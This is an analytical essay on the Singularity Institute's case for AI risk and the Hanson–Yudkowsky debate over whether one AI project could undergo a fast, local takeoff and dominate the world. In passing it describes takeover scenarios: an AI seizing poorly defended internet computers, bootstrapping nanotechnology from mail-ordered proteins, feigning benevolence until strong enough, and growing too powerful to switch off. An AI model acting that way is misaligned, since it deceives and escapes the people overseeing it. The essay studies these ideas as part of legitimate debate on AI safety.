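# Local Fast Takeoff: The Premise Critics Found in the Singularity Institute's Case for AI Risk

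## The Singularity Institute, its argument and its critics

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit whose staff argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might wipe out the human race, and that somebody should work out how to prevent this before anyone builds one. Between 2008 and 2013, several outsiders examined that argument carefully. They did not dismiss it, but they repeatedly found an assumption that the Institute's short summaries left undefended, namely that one AI project would quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world in ability. This assumption can be called local fast takeoff, where "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

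### The Institute and its ideas

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, Yudkowsky first planned for the Institute to build a safe advanced AI itself, because such a system could do enormous good. In January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organisation that had just acquired the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

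The word "singularity" had by then acquired several incompatible meanings. In a 2011 live debate, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky joked that with more foresight the founders would have named the Singularity Institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions", which is a fairly exact description of what they cared about.

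The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which the Institute's writers date to 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes at the head of a later paper, Good calls the first such machine the last invention people ever need to make. He was also hopeful about it, and opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

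Recursive self-improvement drives the explosion. An AI uses its ability to increase that ability, then repeats the process from the higher level. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky allowed that people with brain-computer interfaces might do something similar, with each generation designing the next interface, but he thought an AI rewriting its own source code would be the purest and fastest form. The Institute acknowledged two opposing effects in its short statement of its case, MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Every gain makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easy gains run out.

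A Friendly AI is one whose goals are compatible with human values and stay compatible while it rewrites itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky glossed the word as "benevolent". An Unfriendly AI need not be malicious, since it may have other uses for the energy and materials that people live on. An AI's Friendliness is separate from how far ahead of everyone else it is, a distinction that came up early in the debate. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson wrote a blog post titled "Friendliness Factors" about what allows one competitor to dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could still be perfectly Friendly, and that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title.

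Whole-brain emulation is another way to create machine intelligence. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to write a program that works the same way, rather than design a mind themselves. They could then copy the program or run it faster. The Institute listed emulation research among the conjectured routes to safe AI, reasoning that one could start with people whose motives others already know.

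### What the Institute wanted funded

The Singularity Institute wanted most of all a theory of Friendly AI. It hoped the theory would provide guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, which is a narrower question than whether the AI will do good in the world. In the Institute's own example, nobody could have proved by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspector could have confirmed that it was searching for winning positions and not for losing ones. The guarantees would have to be very strong, because an AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its code in sequence, and any one of them could be catastrophic.

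The Institute thought it would be easier to keep an AI's goals fixed than to give it the right goals at the start. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people. For the same reason, an AI that can foresee the effect of a rewrite should turn down a bad one. But people cannot identify their own values by introspection, so the Institute expected that an AI would have to learn them by observing people, asking them questions, and perhaps scanning their brains.

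The Institute argued that this work should begin before anyone had a general AI to study, because afterwards might be too late. The first AI able to do AI research as well as people might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could devise safety measures, and an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to. The Institute also wanted to start work on models of AI growth, forecasting methods and international cooperation to prevent an arms race. It said it was too small to do all the research itself and hoped to encourage others to join in.

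### The main figures

Yudkowsky was the Institute's best-known researcher and wrote much of what it published. Hanson, his chief opponent, was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had known each other for years and had written on the same blog. In 2011 Yudkowsky told an audience that Hanson was the strongest critic of a localised intelligence explosion "by around an order of magnitude". Hanson thought the scenario had a small chance of coming true, but he considered it worth having someone work on it and named Yudkowsky as a good candidate.

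Ben Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine that worried the Institute. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) introduces him as chairman of the AI company Novamente and founder of a conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work on any kind of problem, as people can. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He also held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though by his own account he directed nothing there except OpenCog. Commenters influenced by the Institute had been telling him that they hoped his project would fail, so that he would not kill everybody, and he replied in an essay hosted on the website of the think tank IEET. He called their view the "Scary Idea", which held that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably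 safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could do this in the worst case, but he had found no argument that it was likely.

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute, although he thought reducing extinction risks was a fairly promising cause for philanthropists.

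The other participant in that conversation was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute. As evidence of support for their ideas, the Institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal and had found nobody. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he puts the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compares working on the problem to looking for a cure when one has a terminal disease.

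### The case in six steps

The most useful short version of the Institute's argument comes from Karnofsky, who needed one in order to say where he disagreed. Paraphrased, it runs:

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI, by which Karnofsky means a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function, that is, a measure of how good each outcome is, and will act so as to make that measure as high as possible.
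3. Its superior intelligence will make it so much more powerful than humans that it can reshape the world to suit its utility function, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. It is therefore crucial that the utility function be reasonably in harmony with what humans want. A Friendly AGI would change the world for the better by human standards; an Unfriendly one would in effect wipe out humanity, or do something worse.
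5. Unless the designers take great care over exactly this, the utility function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of all the things an AGI could pursue.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop a theory of Friendliness, so that the first powerful AGI is a Friendly one. Whoever has the theory could build that AGI, or could pass the theory on to others who are building one.

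This is a critic's restatement, and Karnofsky offered it only as his impression of what the Institute believed. But Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique, and in the comment that Karnofsky printed at the top, he did not dispute the six steps. The six steps also match the Institute's short statement on most points, including the claim that many AIs will become systems that maximise some goal.

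Karnofsky's six steps differ from the Institute's own account in two ways. They give a range of 20 to 100 years, whereas the Institute declined to forecast any date for human-level AI. They also omit the intelligence explosion, with which the Institute's own statement opens; in step 1 the AGI is already far beyond human ability when it arrives. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the Institute, include the explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Goertzel, who also had to assemble the argument himself, listed a sudden takeoff separately in his version.

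### The sequence of the dispute

The exchange took about five years, much of it on blogs.

- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in a long series of posts that begins with one by Hanson on 12 November. Carl Shulman and James Miller contribute guest posts.
- October 2010: Goertzel publishes his essay on the Scary Idea.
- 10 May to 24 June 2011: Karnofsky and Tallinn talk by telephone and then argue by email. Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes part in the call.
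- 29 June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. This is the date on the transcript. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives "Wednesday June 30", but the Wednesday of that week was the 29th.
- May 2012: Karnofsky publishes his critique on Less Wrong, the discussion site to which Yudkowsky had moved from *Overcoming Bias*.
- 2013: The Institute, under its new name, publishes the debate as a book. It contains the 2008 posts, the 2011 transcript, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how fast an intelligence explosion might go.

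Hanson had opened the series with a parable in which a firm named UberTool asks a venture capitalist for money. The firm has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself, use them to make still better ones, and reveal itself only when its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

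He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools and led a team that pursued this idea. In 1968 the team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Despite about as good a start as anyone could ask for, the team never came close to displacing anybody, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs more than a few key insights. It also needs thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

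Yudkowsky thought that AI would be different. In 2011 he described a scenario in which a programming team, much like the hopeful AI teams of the day, has some deep new insights, combines them with other researchers' published work, retreats to its basement for a while, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Hanson took up the phrase and pointed out that it implied the AI in the basement would, for a time, outcompete the entire rest of the world.

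Goertzel expected fairly gradual progress towards an AGI capable of a sudden takeoff, with plenty to learn from early systems. Karnofsky expected teams of people and specialised programs to surpass human ability in any given field before a computer did so alone. Hanson most directly stated the doubt behind both views, asking why one system should outpace all the many people and firms that keep improving their tools, buy from one another and copy what works.

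## What "local fast takeoff" means

Yudkowsky stated the premise most plainly in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post from 1 December 2008 that he and Hanson reprint in their book. He thought AI development would likely bring "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The increase would leave the AI far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

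Local fast takeoff combines three claims: the takeoff is quick (speed), the gains stay inside one project (locality), and the resulting lead is large enough to control what happens next (dominance). A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two, but later writers have often treated them as a single claim. A critic's blog post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines "Foom" as a rise from roughly one person's capability to that of human civilisation within days or hours, after which the AI disempowers or destroys humanity. This definition includes speed and dominance explicitly but leaves locality implicit, by assuming that a single system makes the rise.

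### Speed

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not always measure the speed of a takeoff between the same starting and end points. Hanson understood the claim to be that an AI would go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week. He put this at over twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or sixty doublings, in something like economic output. The world's population accounts for about ten of those orders of magnitude, and the AI would presumably start far below the level of one person. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected that people would work for some years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and by more after that.

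On 11 December Yudkowsky published "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the arguments for them. In it he measured time in serial operations, the steps a processor has to take one after another. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. Yudkowsky called that range a narrow window. He thought an AI's growth would probably miss it, because the AI would either get stuck or improve too fast for people to follow.

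In the same entry, Yudkowsky conceded that the core argument does not need one-week speed, and that a takeoff lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The two-year version therefore relies on secrecy to prevent a response, whereas the one-week version leaves nobody time to react.

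### Locality

A local takeoff can draw on resources from all over the world. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or perhaps legally rents a great deal of computing power. The takeoff is still local because one system controls these resources and keeps the improvements.

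A takeoff is not local if its gains spread widely to others. Hanson had listed several ways this can happen in his November post on what lets one competitor dominate. Rivals learn about the leader's work and copy it, and firms that need inputs from one another share their success with their suppliers. Yudkowsky expected little of this. He thought a well-designed mind would learn so much from so little data that a small group of programmers could teach it before it moved on to a large pool of electronic data. He also thought that AIs built on different designs would struggle to use one another's improvements.

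"Economy-wide" describes how AI projects and firms share the gains. Ordinary people would not necessarily get a share, and Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs as a group might leave people behind even if no single AI left the others behind.

### Dominance

Dominance requires a lead that its holder can turn into control of the world. Nick Bostrom later called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff could be fast and local without producing one. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's capability, doubles its capability every week for ten weeks and then runs out of improvements. It would have grown about a thousandfold without sharing its improvements, but it would still have only about a thousandth of the world's capability.

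Even a very capable AI needs some means of acting. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that orders custom proteins over the internet and uses them to start building nanotechnology. Hanson objected that taking over the world might take more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, given that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson replied that he was only pointing out how much intelligence the scenario would require. A week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to use them to build a small manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world. This disagreement is separate from the one about sharing, so someone could agree with Yudkowsky about locality and still agree with Hanson here.

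Yudkowsky treated dominance as nearly automatic once the other conditions were met. In "Not Taking Over the World" he wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and the AI's makers can specify its goals, they would have to make an effort to avoid taking over the world. Choosing not to use unlimited power would also shape how the world goes.

### The four combinations

Speed and locality combine in four ways.

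| | Local: the gains stay in one project | Economy-wide: the gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (hours to weeks) | One AI outgrows everyone else before they can react. This is the premise in Yudkowsky's original wording. | Many AIs and firms improve together by trading and copying, and the whole economy multiplies within weeks. |
| Slow (years or decades) | One project keeps its improvements secret and pulls ahead over years. Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff belongs here. | Everybody's tools improve at a similar pace, as computers did in the late twentieth century. |

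Dominance is most plausible in the left-hand column, though a fast local takeoff can fizzle out and a slow one can succeed.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described an economy-wide takeoff as his best guess at what Hanson expected from AI. In this scenario, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and skills. Each is good at its own speciality, and none is better than a person at everything. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy take off together, and the benefits spread to their trading partners, including existing people and companies. Growth compounds, with a much shorter doubling time than today's. Yudkowsky admitted this might be a straw man. He had the mechanism roughly right, although Hanson thought whole-brain emulations would probably arrive before hand-written AI.

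Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century, after which the world economy would double every week to month. That puts him between the two rows of the table and firmly in the right-hand column. He also thought Yudkowsky's pace was much too high, but in "Wrapping Up" he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". Yudkowsky had already noticed that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

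A rough calculation supports them. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so an AI that did this in two years would double its ability roughly every five weeks. An economy that doubled every month would grow by the same factor in 20 months. The comparison is loose, because one figure measures an AI's ability and the other measures the world's output. Still, growth is about equally fast in Yudkowsky's slower scenario and Hanson's expected future, and they disagree about whether it happens in a single AI or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky later devoted a section of his 2013 technical report to the question, under the heading "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions".

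### Why acceleration alone is not enough

Many people in 2008 associated the singularity with the claim that technology in general keeps speeding up. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was the best-known advocate of this claim. Yudkowsky had little patience with Kurzweil's graphs, and he was tired of hearing that humanity was already going through an intelligence explosion. He thought that inventing farming and using it to support more inventors was a different process from a program rewriting its own source code, and he wanted people to acknowledge the difference before they argued about whether the results would be similar.

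Local takeoff also differs from general acceleration in that it requires one project to grow faster than the rest of the world. When chips improve, everyone who buys them benefits, so general acceleration can continue for decades without changing who is ahead.

Take the project with a millionth of the world's capability again, and treat capability as a single quantity, which is itself a large simplification. It needs about 20 doublings relative to the world to draw level. If the project doubles every *p* weeks and the world every *w* weeks, the time this takes is

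*t* = 20 / (1/*p* − 1/*w*) weeks.

Suppose the project doubles every week. It catches up with the world in about 20 weeks if the world stands still, and in about 40 if the world doubles every two weeks. If the world also doubles every week, the project never catches up. Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument had included the principle that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. That principle holds in these examples, provided that the difference in growth rates lasts long enough.

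### What a head start is worth

Two projects may also grow at the same rate with one of them ahead. If the leader is ahead by a time *L* and both double every *d*, then the leader is more capable by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

If capability doubles every year, a one-month lead makes the leader about 1.06 times as capable as its rival, a difference nobody would notice. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about 20 times as capable. At the pace Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky, sixty doublings in a week, the leader would be nearly 400 times as capable as a rival one day behind. These figures are illustrations, and nobody in the debate offered them as forecasts. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a much later analysis, likewise argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making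 a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but Yudkowsky expected growth to be less steady. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond, which produces exponential growth, whereas spending the interest leaves the payout constant. Human technology already grew roughly exponentially with human brains doing the research. If the researchers began to improve too, he thought, progress would either fizzle out or grow much faster than exponentially.

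Suppose a project takes eight weeks to double its capability, then four weeks to double it again, then two, and so on, while a rival follows the same path four weeks behind. By week 12 the leader is twice as capable as the rival. By week 15 it is about five times as capable, and less than a week later about 17 times, though it is still four weeks ahead. Physical limits would have to stop this before week 16. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate a real takeoff this way, because it would involve so many bottlenecks and sudden jumps, and he made only qualitative predictions.

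The size of a lead depends on how long copying takes compared with how long doubling takes. If a rival can copy whatever the leader had a week ago, the leader is never effectively more than a week ahead, and with weekly doubling that is only a factor of two. The claims about speed and locality are logically separate, but speed can make locality more likely. In an ordinary industry, knowledge leaks between companies as employees change jobs and engineers study rival products, and this keeps the companies level. Those leaks happen on a human timescale, so if an AI doubles in hours, they may come too late to matter.

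### Getting rich and taking over

The first project to develop a new technology can earn a great deal of money without gaining control of the world, as in the case Hanson described in "Emulations Go Foom". Several projects race to produce the first working emulation of a human brain. Hanson could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because few approaches seem feasible and success attracts enormous investment. The leader cuts its costs and starts selling emulated workers, perhaps after months or years of waiting for regulators and customers. It might make many trillions of dollars more than its competitors, but Hanson thought that, without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, it would still not be far enough ahead to take over.

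By the lead formula, if the leading project doubled every month by itself and shared nothing, a year's lead would put it ahead by a factor of about 4,000. Hanson's leader, however, has to sell its product to earn revenue, and the rapid growth comes later, when the whole economy has adopted emulations. His conclusion therefore depends much more on trade and leaks than on the lead being short.

Carl Shulman objected to this point in the comments. He argued that a project could choose its first emulations for loyalty rather than for the wages they could earn. It could scan experts who share its ideology, make millions of copies of them, buy up much of the world's computing hardware, and have the copies improve emulation technology in private. A government could do the same with carefully chosen loyal citizens, and Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes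 would leave the technology to a private firm. Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects would choose people for sanity and earning power, that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that early copies would probably not cooperate well enough to hold a cartel together. In Shulman's scenario, a large first-mover advantage could become dominance, but only if the leader gives up easy profits and keeps its gains private.

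### The odds in 2008

Hanson put numbers on the disagreement early, in "Setting the Stage" on 18 November 2008. He thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. Their largest disagreement seemed to him to be over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. In the reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky said he had not invented the idea, but he did not comment on the number.

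Hanson's figure covers more than locality. It applies to a single hand-coded AI suddenly gaining overwhelming power, and Hanson expected emulations to come first. Some of his doubt must therefore be about the route and the pace. He did not say how likely one project would be to outgrow the world if hand-coded AI came first and improved quickly, so we cannot isolate his view of locality.

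## Which steps of the Institute's case need the premise

Karnofsky's six steps never mention a second AI. In step 3, an AGI is so much more powerful than humans that it can reshape the world and they cannot stop it. But other AIs might stop it. If thousands of AIs are about equally capable, one of them can be far more capable than any human and still have no more control over events than a large company has today. Step 3 needs local fast takeoff to get from "more powerful than humans" to "able to reshape the world".

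If the takeoff is not local, the Institute can't conclude that a single system would become dominant, because progress shared by all projects would give none of them a lead.

| Step | Without locality | Without speed | Without dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5: AGI may come, it will maximise something, and careless designers will give it bad goals | Stand | Stand | Stand |
| 3: it can reshape the world and nobody can stop it | Fails: other AIs can stop it | Stands if the project stays ahead and nobody intervenes | Fails by definition |
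| 4: its goals are therefore crucial | Weakens: it is one AI among many | Stands, but people have time to check the goals | Weakens: its goals matter as a powerful company's do |
| 6: the first AGI must be Friendly, so the theory has to come first | Weakens: the first AGI is not special | Weakens: the theory can come later, before the lead is decisive | Weakens: people can learn from failures |

### The steps that survive

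Steps 1, 2 and 5 concern what machines could be like, so they don't depend on how many there are. Yudkowsky's evidence for step 1 was partly physical. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no reason to think that the brain's software was any closer to its limits than its hardware. Hanson agreed that evolution's stupidity suggests substantial room for better mental designs, but he doubted that anyone would find many of them quickly. On step 5, Yudkowsky held that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe the values a Friendly AI needs. If he was right, every AI developer would face this problem, however many there were.

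One can accept these steps and reject the premise. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan went through a list of claims about AI risk. He agreed that an AI with the wrong values might hide them until it was nearly certain of victory. He disagreed with the next claim, that AIs might gain capability very rapidly, because he thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky.

### The conclusions that need the premise

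Without the premise of a local fast takeoff, the first conclusion to lose support is that one system's goals will settle the future. Hanson used Engelbart's team as an example, asking: if its head start had given it a decent chance of displacing the rest of industry, shouldn't everyone else have worried about how "friendly" its members were? He allowed that small teams have sometimes gained disproportionate power suddenly, and he was sure that people who saw this coming had judged the team's friendliness in the usual human ways. People would need to judge one AI among many similarly, perhaps with a good deal of caution, but its design would not be the last important decision humans make.

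The same goes for the claim that there is no second try. In Yudkowsky's default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift until it is smart enough to guarantee that its rewrites preserve them, after which they never change. People could still correct the mistake by switching the AI off and building a better one, unless it was too powerful to switch off. Without locality, other AIs might contain the faulty one, and the next developer could avoid the error. (Yudkowsky also feared that a population of AIs would combine against people, but that is a separate argument.) A slow local takeoff would give developers many tries at a weak AI, but still only one at an AI that goes on to dominate.

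Hanson's usual advice about distant problems explains why the theory's deadline depends on the premise. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a much later interview, he says people should expect to wait on most problems until they appear in a substantial form. Saving resources until then leaves more to work with, so anyone who wants to start early has to argue that the problem is an exception. Local fast takeoff is such an argument, because the first substantial sign of trouble might come only days before the AI took over.

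If the takeoff lasts years, the theory only has to be ready before the AI's lead becomes decisive, which may be long after the first general AI appears. In the meantime, developers could take the precautions Hanson listed in a December 2008 post on Overcoming Bias: isolate their creations, test their values, and slow development enough to keep track of it. He thought projects would be about careful enough if they all agreed that the problem was very serious, so the main danger came from the most biased project leaders. Yudkowsky replied to this sort of proposal that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has the intended values. They disagree here about how well a weak AI's behaviour predicts a strong one's, and knowing whether the takeoff would be local does not resolve that disagreement.

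Finally, the premise makes small projects important. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's later description of the scenario, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then apply a big innovation in software architecture. In the Institute's case, such a group can destroy or save the world because it can outgrow the rest of it. In Karnofsky's step 6, the developer of a Friendliness theory can either build the AGI or pass the theory on. Without locality, building one Friendly AI would add one well-behaved AI to a great many others. Passing the theory on would still help, but it would have to reach most developers, not only the leading one.

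Yudkowsky's own plans also depended on the premise. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that if he believed a hard takeoff was impossible, he would turn to human intelligence enhancement, brain emulation or AI that does not take off. He would also put more effort into promoting cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson warned that acting on the premise could do harm even if it was false. He argued that a project that announces a plan for its AI to take over could cause a serious and harmful conflict even in a world where new AIs cannot easily do so.

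### "Friendliness Factors"

Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on this dependence in the first week of their debate. In "Friendliness Factors" (16 November 2008), Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He asked how much better the best firm's product would be than the second best, the average or the worst. Larger gaps should make each competitor worry more that this round will be its last. The version of the post in the book lists fifteen factors.

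Several factors widen the gap between competitors. They may have unequal resources, and winning one round may help a firm win the next, which Hanson called cumulative advantage. If a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth, the first to grab it gains a further advantage. The gap also grows with the effort competitors put in before anyone evaluates their work, and with legal barriers that stop them sharing information or inputs. It is wider, too, when a design is "lumpy", meaning that its quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Lumpiness matters a great deal for AI because, if a few deep insights are most of what a mind needs, the team that has them could leap ahead.

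Information leaks and firms' need for inputs from one another also narrow the gap. Shared standards help rivals understand and use what leaks. Antitrust action can keep a few competitors from winning too much. Competitors that own large shares in one another, or have the same values, mind less if another wins, so they can tolerate a larger gap but also share more information. If there are enough niches, each competitor can adapt to a different one, and they may all survive.

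The remaining three do not clearly belong on either side. With more competitors, the best has a smaller lead over the second best but a larger lead over the average. Demand may be very sensitive to quality or hardly sensitive, and users may all prefer the same product whatever its quality.

Hanson thought that information had become much leakier over history and that this boded well. He advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate the next really big innovation to promote whatever narrows the gap between competitors. Trade, shared standards and antitrust law would make it less likely that any AI dominates, whereas the Institute's remedy, a theory of Friendliness, is supposed to make a dominant AI safe.

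Yudkowsky replied irritably at first, complaining about the title. Hanson had described an innovation as "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky, who used the word only for an AI's values and behaviour, questioned whether Hanson was familiar with his positions. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and agreed that they affect how soon, how much and why people need to worry about Friendliness.

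That was a substantial concession by the Institute's best-known researcher. It means the urgency of the Institute's work depends on facts about leaks, standards and lumpy designs, which its short summaries did not discuss.

Yudkowsky also suggested more factors. He paid most attention to three:

- **Structure variance:** competitors with more varied designs will perform more unequally.
- **Recursivity:** the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.
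- **Self-optimisation:** the curve of improvement that he saw implied in Hanson's cumulative advantage.

He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. He also expected AI projects to share less. Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but projects with different values, each hoping to reach the "Holy Grail" first, would be less willing to cooperate. Any number of people can in principle use a good design, but an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers might also defend them against other AIs.

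Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but he was not sure what recursivity meant, and he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams that make tools. The two sides now largely agreed on which facts mattered, but they argued about those facts for the next month.

### "What Core Argument?"

On 30 November, in "Stuck In Throat", Hanson tried to separate the premise from the rest of the case. He summarised Yudkowsky's position in four paragraphs and did not disagree with the last, which concluded that if nobody can prevent all other attempts at AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with a Friendly one. He found the earlier paragraphs hard to accept, above all the idea that an AI might double its ability in an hour. He thought the key issues came from this timescale being so much shorter than the lead one team has over another and the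 time others need to react. He later told Yudkowsky that, given these assumptions, he might well join his coalition.

Hanson wrote a blunter post, *What Core Argument?*, on Overcoming Bias on 10 December. People kept asking him to go back to the core of the argument, and he answered that there was not much there. He reduced it to the claim that someone may soon invent a new architecture that lets a single AI take over in a week. Most of the post is about whether anybody has good reason to expect such fast growth, and Hanson found three of Yudkowsky's reasons inadequate. It hardly mentions goals or human values.

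One argument was a comparison with the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Hanson asked why anyone should accept these as the right precedents, when the usual historical trends and most specialists pointed to much slower growth. Another argument was that growth can accelerate to infinity in a mathematical model where two things speed each other up, if the model leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. Hanson objected that in reality dozens of factors interact, and they usually add up to exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. The third argument was that human brains are full of flaws. Hanson accepted that flaws leave room for improvement, but not that they show how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements in a short time.

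Yudkowsky answered in the comments that an AI could get past human level just by correcting the flaws. He estimated that scientists spend so much thought on red herrings and silly ideas that avoiding them would make the thinking part of science alone at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Hanson's post isolates the premise but does not separate its two parts, locality and speed. He specifies a single AI, but almost all his objections are to the rate of growth. Persuading everyone that a takeoff would last two years would not have refuted Yudkowsky's slower version, with one well-guarded project. Hanson's remark a few days earlier that locality was the real sticking point is therefore the better diagnosis.

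Yudkowsky had already explained, on 9 December, that he did not rest his case on a single core argument because he thought several arguments led to the same conclusion. He gave three short ones. He first noted that computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, and asked what would happen if computers did the research. He then argued that the upward slope must be steep, because humans resemble chimpanzees in brain design but are far more powerful. Finally, he noted that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and asked readers to imagine an AI that suddenly acquires a thousand times as much power. He thought a hard takeoff could occur even if only one of these arguments were true. He cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that lawyers avoid offering juries several alternative motives for a murder, although "at least one of these is true" is more probable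 than "all of these are true".

Having several independent reasons does make a fast takeoff more likely. If each of three reasons had a 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But Yudkowsky's three reasons mainly support speed, and a fast takeoff need not be local. Many firms could own computers that do research, and rivals could also buy a thousand times more hardware. If a fast takeoff had only a 10% chance of staying inside one project, the chance of a local fast takeoff would be under 7% on these figures, and more reasons for speed could never raise it above 10%. Yudkowsky needed his other arguments, about how little data a good mind requires and how hard it is to share improvements between designs, to raise the chance that a fast takeoff would stay inside one project.

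### The repaired argument

With the premise written in as step 3, the argument runs:

1. Someone may build an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years.
2. The AGI will act to maximise a utility function.
3. The project that builds the first AGI will keep its gains and grow too quickly for anyone to catch up or intervene, until its AGI controls what happens to the world.
4. So the first AGI's utility function will settle the future.
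5. Unless its designers take great care, that function will be Unfriendly, and the AGI will wipe out humanity or do something worse.
6. So if anyone builds an AGI, humanity will survive only if the designers of the first one take great care.

This much of the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But the argument is weaker if the premises are only probable. Karnofsky's version of step 2 includes the word "likely", and a careful defender would hedge steps 3 and 5 as well. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

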